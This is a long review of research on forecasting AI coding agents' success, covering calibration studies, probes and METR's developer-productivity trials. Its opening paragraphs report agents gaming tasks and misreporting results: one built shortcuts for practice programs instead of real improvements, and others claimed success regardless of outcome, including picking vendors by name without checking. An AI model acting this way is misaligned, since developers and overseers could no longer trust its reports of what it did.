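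Most of the error came from agents overestimating how well their solutions would work on new cases. Solutions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the agents expected a drop of only 5.5 points. In half of the attempts, the agent mentioned that its solution might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those attempts were just as far off. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, built shortcuts for the practice programs instead of improving the core software, and measured the speedup only on those programs.

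*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) offers an explanation, based on a small study of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating business software. Across the study, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the goal. In one case, an agent told to buy only from American vendors chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, without checking their addresses. Its code ran without errors. The paper argues that agents get clear feedback when code fails to run but very little when it runs and does the wrong thing.

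The agents in OWE-Bench were better at ranking their own finished attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice among the eight would have given, compared with 50% for choosing by the score on the provided cases. A developer could therefore use an agent's forecasts to choose among several finished solutions, even though the forecasts are too high. Early monitors failed, but these forecasts had more information because they used the logs of whole attempts, which often included the agent's own measurements.

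Agents' predictions of their running time usually err in the opposite direction from their predictions of token use. For *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median forecast | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
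| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

General optimism can't explain both kinds of error, because an optimistic agent would expect to finish sooner than it does. The errors are also large enough to make the forecasts hard to use for planning. If GPT-6 Astra forecasts 30 minutes and is wrong by its typical factor, the run will take either about 10 minutes or nearly an hour and a half.

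### Forecasts that are too high and forecasts that cannot rank

A developer can correct for an agent's overconfidence, but not if the agent can't tell which tasks it is more likely to complete. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 30. Both give 50 of the tasks a 90% chance of success and the other 50 a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Tasks | Successes, agent A | Successes, agent B |
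|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 70% | 50 | 5 | 15 |

Both agents forecast an 80% chance of success on average but succeed 30% of the time, so they are equally overconfident. If the tasks are like the two-hour example, a developer who trusts the forecasts would delegate all 100 tasks, whichever agent they used. Each task would then take 129.5 minutes on average, compared with 120 by hand.

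Recalibration replaces each forecast with the success rate that followed similar forecasts in the past. For agent A, 90% becomes 50% and 70% becomes 10%. The developer now delegates only the tasks in the 50% group, and the average time falls to 111.25 minutes. For agent B, both forecasts become 30%, which is below break-even, so the developer does everything by hand. This stops the developer from wasting time on agent B's failures, but recalibration can't identify the 30 tasks that agent B would complete. It leaves the AUC unchanged, at 0.74 for agent A and 0.5 for agent B.

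Kaddour and colleagues measured GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gaps between forecast and outcome. Asking the model to look for bugs reduced the average gap from 42 points to 30, while a simple statistical recalibration of the forecasts from ordinary reviews reduced it to 1. The recalibrated forecasts were still no better at ranking the attempts, with an AUC of 0.58. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so recalibrating them would give almost every task about the same 22% chance of success.

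*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found the same limit in the probabilities that four small open-weight models assigned to their own tokens. Recalibration made those probabilities much more accurate on average, but they predicted outcomes little better than assuming the average pass rate for every task. In other coding tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found signals with the same problem as agent A's: they ranked outputs usefully but were unsafe to treat as probabilities.

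Barkan and colleagues showed that a model can earn more by correcting its overconfidence. They offered each model nine coding contracts, one at a time, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, was accepting only about half the time. It could already rank the contracts better than chance, and although its ranking did not improve, its profits rose once it started turning some down. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

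A developer who wants to recalibrate an agent's forecasts needs a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes on similar tasks. If half of 50 such forecasts came true, the margin of error on that 50% is about 14 percentage points. The developer may have to start a new record when the model changes.

### Reading a model's internal states

While producing text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These may contain information about its chance of success that its stated forecast leaves out. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small statistical model, to predict the outcome from the activations.

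In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested probes on three small, older open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models worked on shell commands, database queries and short Python functions, with at most ten turns per task. The best-performing probe took the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each action, averaged them over the attempt, compressed the result to 64 numbers and converted these into a probability of success. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a predictor based on token probabilities.

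The probe was also well calibrated, with an average gap of 2 to 7 percentage points between forecasts and outcomes. Some of this calibration is expected, because the researchers fitted the probe to known outcomes from the same collection of tasks. It is unknown whether the probe would stay calibrated on other work.

These AUCs also come from comparing single attempts at different tasks, so the probe may mostly be recognizing which tasks are hard. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used activations to compare attempts at the same task, the early signal was close to chance. The probe also uses actions from the whole attempt, so its published accuracy is for a forecast made at the end of the attempt.

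Most developers couldn't use such a probe. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that commercial services generally don't expose a model's internal states, and most don't expose token probabilities either. Running the agent several times at every step to check whether its answers agree is usually too slow and expensive. Developers using a closed model can have a small separate model score the agent's actions, as *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) proposes, or ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could build a probe, but it would need past attempts with known outcomes. Mammen and colleagues had between 200 and 1,014 tasks of each type.

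## How well developers forecast the benefit: the METR experiments

Developers can also forecast for themselves where AI will save time. They might judge this better than an agent because they know the code, the project's standards and their own working speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested developers' forecasts in a randomized trial at METR. The trial's estimate of AI's effect on speed is out of date, because the assistants were much weaker than today's. Its evidence about forecasting still matters because, as of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared developers' own estimates of AI's benefit with a measured effect on the same people.

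### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the language Haskell. They had worked on their project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 changes to it. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

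Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for each task. Developers could use any tool they liked, or none, when AI was allowed, but otherwise had to avoid generative AI. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and were paid $150 an hour.

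One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function in stdlib, a JavaScript library. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function counted each extra exclamation mark as another sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. Nobody can know how long the developer would have taken with AI, so the trial had to compare averages over many tasks.

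Developers reported their active working time on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues then fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ log F + ε,

where T is the time taken, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The effect of allowing AI, as a percentage change in time, is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for differences in difficulty that the coin flips left by chance. The tasks with AI allowed had an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

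Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%, partly because the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder.

The developers had expected the opposite, and so had the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whose forecasts Becker and colleagues also collected. The researchers gave the economists and machine-learning experts details of the trial and the projects, and paid them for accurate forecasts. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes two hours without AI.

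| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% shorter | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 74 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 91 minutes |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter | 96 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% longer | 143 minutes |

On such a task, the average developer expected to save 29 minutes but lost 23. After weeks of using the tools, the developers still believed they had saved 24 minutes.

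### Forecasting the work and forecasting the benefit

The same developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for the rest, so the forecasts accounted for 41% and 35% of the variation in time.

Like the AUC, a correlation is unaffected by any error that all the forecasts share. If a developer forecasts 30, 60 and 120 minutes for three tasks and they take 45, 90 and 180, the correlation is 1, even though every task took 50% longer than forecast. Developers could therefore have a good sense of the size of each task and still be wrong about how AI would change the time it takes.

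Developers can learn from experience to forecast how long a task will take more easily than they can learn to forecast the benefit of AI. After finishing a task, a developer can compare the forecast with the time it actually took. But the benefit of AI is the difference between the time the task takes with AI and the time it takes without, and the developer observes only one of these.

Keeping records of task times does little to help a developer measure AI's effect. The trial's confidence interval implies that the time for a single task varied widely even after allowing for the forecast, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.85. If a developer recorded 16 tasks, half with AI and half without, and measured no difference, the 95% interval would run from a 45% speedup to an 83% slowdown. To have even odds of detecting a 19% slowdown, the developer would need about 190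 tasks, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work if each task takes two hours.

The developers' forecasts of AI's benefit were somewhat informative, however. In an appendix, Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by predicted speedup. AI slowed developers less on tasks where they had predicted a greater speedup, and it didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. The developers resembled agent A in the earlier recalibration example, whose forecasts were far too high but higher for the tasks it was more likely to complete.

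A developer who had known this in early 2025 could have avoided the slowdown by using AI only for the tasks with the highest forecasts. That would have saved no time compared with working by hand, because even the best group of tasks only broke even. The groups are also small, and Becker and colleagues warn that the trial can't support firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

The developers were free not to use AI, so if they had known which tasks it would lengthen, they could have done those by hand and avoided the slowdown. For this reason, Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as one of five likely causes. In terms of the break-even calculation, the developers overestimated the AI's chance of success and delegated tasks for which it was too low.

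The developers may also have valued something other than time. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer who finds an hour of reviewing and prompting less tiring than an hour of coding may reasonably accept the task taking longer. That could explain why they kept using AI, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

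### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens, and METR's labellers classified the activity in the recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the reported times, Becker and colleagues had 84 hours of video left, covering 74 tasks.

When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and somewhat more time doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

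If those shares held throughout the trial, a task that took 100 minutes by hand would have taken 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of review and cleaning and 5 of waiting. The savings on coding and searching didn't make up for those 16 minutes plus the time spent on prompts. The 9% for review and cleaning may leave out some of the work that faulty output caused, because testing and debugging were counted separately. The shares are approximate, since the labellers started with shorter recordings and developers often didn't record small changes after review.

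Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated. This figure doesn't measure the share of tasks the AI could complete, because one task could involve many suggestions, and a developer could accept one and then rewrite it. After rejecting a suggestion, developers either tried another prompt or gave up and restored the old code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the solution by hand.

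All the developers reported having to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three-quarters read every line. They took this care partly because reviewers expected code to follow local conventions and to come with tests and documentation. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code an edit belongs. Another pointed out that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, and that the model didn't have this information. Knowledge like this is seldom written down, so putting it into a prompt also takes time.

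### Objections to the trial

METR studied only sixteen developers and didn't choose them at random. The 246 tasks give reasonable evidence about these developers, and the estimate hardly changes with the method of analysis. But a different group might have given a different result, and allowing for that somewhat widens the interval, whose lower end was already only a 2% slowdown. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and the rest were faster. The evidence that developers misjudged the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the slowdown. Even at the favourable end of the interval, AI saved no time, while developers believed it had cut their time by a fifth.

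Critics gave more weight to the developers' inexperience with Cursor. Although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave each developer a short live training session. Becker and colleagues found that developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI changed the slowdown little. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

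Only one developer in the original analysis had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. That developer's tasks showed a speedup of about 25%, which some readers took as a sign that skilled users do benefit. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had in fact used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and with his tasks included, the estimated speedup for the experienced group is about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would have helped, and Becker and colleagues leave that possibility open.

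Becker and colleagues largely accept the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. Before each task, the developers rated their experience with that type of work. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they had more experience, and on tasks where they expected to need little documentation. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, did not see how an agent could do better there. The researchers say their results are compatible with large speedups in new projects and unfamiliar code.

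The trial could also have gone wrong in more mundane ways, and the researchers checked several of them.

| Possible flaw | Check | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their time | Use the length of the screen recordings | 25%, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Include only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
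| Developers left some tasks unfinished | Include only developers who finished all of theirs | 21% |
| Some changes never received a review | Assume an hour of later work for one condition and none for the other | 14% or 23%, depending on the condition |
| METR assigned 25 early tasks by another method | Leave them out | 20% |

Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI, and this explanation is harder to rule out. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, although a difference that large could arise by chance and longer code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than those who said it hadn't. If extra work explained the slowdown, we would expect them to have been slowed more.

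These checks do not show that the 19% applies to later tools. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 was available. METR already had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. An agent that supplied those would remove much of the cleanup.

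### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published its results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Allowing AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% interval from a 38% speedup to a 9% slowdown. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% speedup to a 9% slowdown.

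Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is large, but only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the second experiment was missing many of the tasks on which AI might have helped most.

As in the first trial, developers had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

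Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 114 minutes each and the other three to 30 minutes each. The total time falls from 1,200 minutes to 888, a speedup of 26%. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures a speedup of only 5%, however carefully the researchers randomize the rest.

This bias arises only if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. Otherwise, the withheld tasks would be no different from the submitted ones. The first trial suggests that developers can roughly rank tasks by how much AI will help but overestimate the benefit. AI would therefore probably have sped up the withheld tasks more than the submitted ones, though perhaps by less than the developers expected.

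Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier, which makes working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. A developer might brief an agent, work on something else for half an hour, then spend ten minutes reviewing the result. The time reported for the task could include only the briefing and review, or some or all of the half hour as well. Some participants told METR that this made their time hard to report. The same uncertainty affects the break-even rule, where the threshold was 0.37 or 0.59 depending on whether the agent's running time was counted.

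Developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. When they had agents, they also chose different kinds of work, favoring what the agents did well. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the experiment very weak evidence for the size of that increase.

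### A reanalysis by expected benefit

METR published the data, and the following month the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used it to check whether developers' forecasts again separated the more promising tasks from the less promising ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates an average speedup of 6% over the whole sample. The estimated speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest.

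This agrees with the pattern in the first trial, but the evidence is weak. TFD first used the expected saving in minutes directly, got odd results, and then experimented with thresholds. The post acknowledges that a high threshold produced a larger difference and that its author wanted an estimate leaning towards large speedups. Trying several thresholds and keeping one with a big difference will often produce a difference even in random data.

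TFD also gives no confidence intervals. The two groups differ by seven percentage points, but METR's interval for the new developers alone is 24 points wide, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The threshold is set in minutes saved, so it depends on the length of the task as well as the expected percentage saving. A job expected to shrink from ten hours to nine falls in the high group, though the expected saving is only 10%, while one expected to shrink from 90 minutes to 40 falls in the low group with an expected saving of 56%. A comparison based on the expected percentage, like the one in the first trial, would be easier to interpret.

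If the estimates are right, AI saved time in both groups, so a developer who cared only about time should have used it for every task, whatever the forecasts were. But in the first trial, knowing which tasks belonged in the top group could have kept developers from losing time.

TFD also makes a rough allowance for the missing tasks and developers. It assumes that half of each were missing and that AI helped them about as much as the most favourable cases in the data, which gives a speedup of 20%. The largest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD uses the 20% to gauge how much selection might matter, not as a best guess, because the submitted tasks cannot show what happened on the others.

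### Faster work and more valuable work

A survey can include people who refuse to work without AI, but it has to rely on respondents' own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It published the results in May.

The survey asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work the person produced with AI (value). The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three differently worded questions.

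The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends a day with an agent building an interactive dashboard that would have taken three days by hand. The speed gain is 3x. Without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent the day on other work. If the dashboard is worth 1.2 times as much as that work, the gain in value is only 1.2x.

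The break-even rule has the same limitation. It counts a successful attempt as saving h, the time the task would take by hand, which is right only if the developer would otherwise have done the task. If nobody would have done the task by hand, a success is worth only as much as the finished task. Developers who count the full h for such tasks will delegate too many of them and believe they have saved more time than they have.

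Measures of output raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers there more than twice as productive, a much weaker conclusion than an eightfold gain in productivity.

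Even the answers about value may be too high. METR recruited a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same number, but the answers differed noticeably. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

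METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. One explanation, which METR thinks slightly more likely than the others, is that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates towards the truth. They may instead have given the trial too much weight, or done work that suits AI less well.

A year later, the typical respondent estimated from memory that the gain in value in March 2025 had been 1.3x, when the trial measured a slowdown. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work. The respondents' estimate also can't show that the trial was wrong, since even the trial's own participants misjudged the effect just after finishing.

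### A fixed task in late 2026

After the follow-up, METR considered several other designs. It could pay more and run shorter experiments, which would make developers more willing to work without AI. It could also allow or forbid AI for all of a developer's tasks, which would stop developers from picking tasks but might drive away even more AI enthusiasts. A third option was to give everyone the same task.

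METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, is a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

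Developers in the pilot couldn't withhold an unsuitable task, and counting only active human time avoids some of the confusion about how to count hours while an agent is running. But everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8x figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much time either saves over working by hand. The figure also comes from a single task whose result a program can measure, which is the kind of work agents do best. And because METR chose the task, the pilot can't show whether developers with late-2026 agents have become better at choosing what to delegate.

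## How developers learn where a tool is reliable

Developers who use an agent every day build up a sense of which tasks it can complete. They generalize from the few dozen or few hundred tasks they have seen it attempt. How well this works depends largely on how regular the agent's failures are and how long the agent stays the same.

### A model of an uneven tool

Gans models a user who can't see where a tool is strong and where it is weak. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each is a number. The correct answer varies randomly along the line (as Brownian motion), so the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.

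The tool knows the correct answer at scattered points, with an average of L points per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line between their answers and reads off the value. If the known points are at a and b and the task is at x, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 one unit from either end and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6.

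The user gains 1 − error/q from using the tool and 0 from working without it, where q is the size of error that cancels the benefit. The value of q is larger when mistakes do less harm. A user who can't see the known points must use the tool for every task or for none, and needs to know the average error across all tasks to decide.

The average gap is 1/L, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps contain more tasks. The average gap around a task is the mean squared gap divided by the mean gap. For points scattered completely at random, this is (2/L²)/(1/L) = 2/L. The average error is a sixth of that, 1/(3L), and the expected payoff is 1 − 1/(3Lq). Using the tool without local knowledge therefore pays when

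q ≥ 1/(3L).

The derivation is sound under these assumptions. Anyone who used the average gap of 1/L would set the threshold at 1/(6L), half the correct value.

### The inspection paradox and benchmark averages

Statisticians call this overexposure to long gaps the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should therefore stay off the bridge, even though its average span is only 5 metres.

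In the model, a limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. The average error on the bridge is 6.8/6 = 1.13, so a user who relies on the tool everywhere loses 0.13 per task. A user who could see the pylons would use the tool on the short spans, where the average payoff is 0.67, and at the ends of the long spans, where the error stays below 1 within about 1.2 metres of each pylon. Tasks that closely resemble something the tool knows can therefore be worth delegating even in a weak area.

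A benchmark that gives every kind of task equal weight can overstate a tool's reliability, because workers' tasks fall more often in the wide gaps between the points where the tool is reliable. Gans shows that this can mislead an organization into adopting a tool that slows its workers down. If those points are scattered randomly, the benchmark makes the tool look twice as reliable as workers find it.

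Coding benchmarks don't necessarily have this bias. SWE-bench uses real issues, so common kinds of bug appear often, and sudo L7 is a deliberate collection of tasks on which models failed. Developers may also work mostly where the tool is strong, since models learn from large amounts of public code, which includes many examples of common kinds of work. If 80% of the walk were on the 2-metre spans, the walker's average would be 3.2 metres, well below the benchmark's 5. A developer can't tell from the model alone whether a published score is too high or too low for their work.

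A better tool can remain just as uneven. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the walker's average to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. The placement of new pylons matters more. Adding one in the middle of each 8-metre span reduces the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, compared with 6.6 metres if they go in the middle of the 2-metre spans. The average span is 3.33 metres in both cases, so the two improvements would get the same score on a benchmark that counted every span once. Developers can therefore see a model's scores rise without much change in the failures they meet.

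### Where coding differs from the model

In the model, the loss from relying on the tool grows without limit as the error grows. Tests and review cap that loss for developers who catch the failure. In the earlier two-hour example, a developer who catches a failure loses 135 minutes on top of the briefing, review and bill, whether the change was slightly wrong or hopeless. Failures that review misses fit the model more closely, because the loss depends on how much damage they do.

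Gans also considers users who pay to check how reliable the tool is on a task before relying on it, which is worthwhile if the check costs less than the losses it prevents. Code review is a weaker safeguard because it happens after the attempt. It can keep a bad change out of the project, but it can't recover what the developer spent on briefing and running the tool.

Also unlike Gans's tool, coding agents can give different answers to the same task. A developer who sees one failure can't be sure whether the task was too hard or the attempt was unlucky, and so learns less about the agent's limits from each attempt.

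### Why learning takes so many attempts

Gans treats learning as drawing a map of the tool's errors from noisy observations, on the assumption that similar tasks have similar errors. Suppose the user always tests the tool where they are least certain. After an initial period, the greatest remaining uncertainty anywhere on the map is at most about

4s²G/t,

where t is the number of observations, s² is the noise in each one, and G is the most that t observations could reveal about the map. G grows faster when tasks differ in more ways. For one of the rougher maps that his formulas cover, halving this limit takes about four times as many observations if tasks differ along one dimension, and 64 times as many if they differ along five.

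Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the formula gives a minimum pace of learning, so developers could learn faster. Testing every kind of task takes many attempts. If three yes-or-no features of a task affect the agent's chances, there are eight kinds of task, and trying each ten times takes 80 attempts. With six features, there are 64 kinds and 640 attempts, which is about a year's work at 12 attempts a week. Even then, if five of the ten attempts at one kind succeeded, the estimated success rate would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Developers need fewer attempts if the features act separately, because what they learn from one kind of task then applies to many others.

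Automated tests help by giving a fairly clear result within minutes, but they can miss maintenance problems that appear only weeks or months later. A developer may therefore learn which tasks the assistant can do well enough to pass review long before learning which tasks it can do with code that is easy to change.

Caution can stop developers from learning where a tool is reliable. In Gans's model, a cautious user delegates a task only if even a pessimistic estimate of the error is acceptable. The tasks they avoid produce no new evidence, so the estimates for those tasks never improve. If a new version of the tool gets better only at tasks unlike those the user delegates, the user sees no improvement. Users can more easily discover improvements on tasks similar to those they already delegate, because good results on the delegated tasks make the similar ones look safer.

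Trying a new model on a kind of task that an earlier one usually failed can save time overall, even if the trial will probably fail. Suppose a developer stopped delegating one kind of two-hour task because the agent completed only 10% of them. The developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new model completes 90%, and otherwise expects no improvement. Trying it once loses about 15 minutes on average. The trial has a 26% chance of success, and a success would raise the estimated chance of completing the next such task to 65%. At that rate, delegating saves about 38 minutes per task on average. The trial therefore saves an expected 10 minutes or so on each later task of that kind, which makes up for the expected loss if there are at least two.

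### How people generalize from successes and failures

Real people may not update their beliefs by the rules of probability, as Gans's users do. An early experiment, reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested what kinds of failure people can learn to anticipate. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and rejecting advice earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers made the task itself impossible to learn, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

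In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. That worker made most of their mistakes before about the 45th object. Workers did worse when Marvin's failures followed two separate rules, or when the objects had more visible features.

Randomness in Marvin's failures made the greatest difference. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted a rule and never on the others, workers gradually learned the rule. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share choosing correctly stayed near 50%. This may be partly because workers had little to gain from learning the rule, as accepting advice on the safer objects earned an average of only 1 cent in that case. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers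 as likely spam, which may make learning look easier than it was.

To their users, coding agents probably look like the version with failures on both sides. Success depends mostly on the task, but a developer can see only some of the features that affect it. Two tasks that look alike to the developer can therefore have different outcomes, which makes the failures seem random.

Language models widened the problem because people also had to judge them on subjects they had never seen them attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions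 led to no revision. When people did generalize, they could be badly wrong. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track players' positions in a football puzzle became more confident about an almost identical puzzle, which the model failed.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched best when people would use a model for anything it seemed more than 50% likely to get right. It matched worst when they required 99% confidence, because people expected too much of it after seeing a correct answer. The evidence for that reversal is thin, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs, and the expectations came from a program trained to imitate the participants. The study also tested models that are now outdated, and it used quiz questions rather than programming tasks.

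In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids slightly more than failures on complex ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

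These participants seem to have been too cautious about the best version of the tool. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and bid the average winnings, they would have offered 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Their lower bids may partly reflect dislike of risk or doubts about the prompts they had to write themselves. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, expected too much, so no single correction would suit everyone.

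Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool with strange weaknesses if they can learn the pattern. For example, people easily decide when to use a calculator, even though it is excellent at arithmetic and useless for conversation. In the researchers' experiment, failures depended on the diagram's complexity in every group, so both patterns were fairly easy to notice. Such patterns are much harder for developers to notice in coding agents.

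### What practitioners chose to delegate

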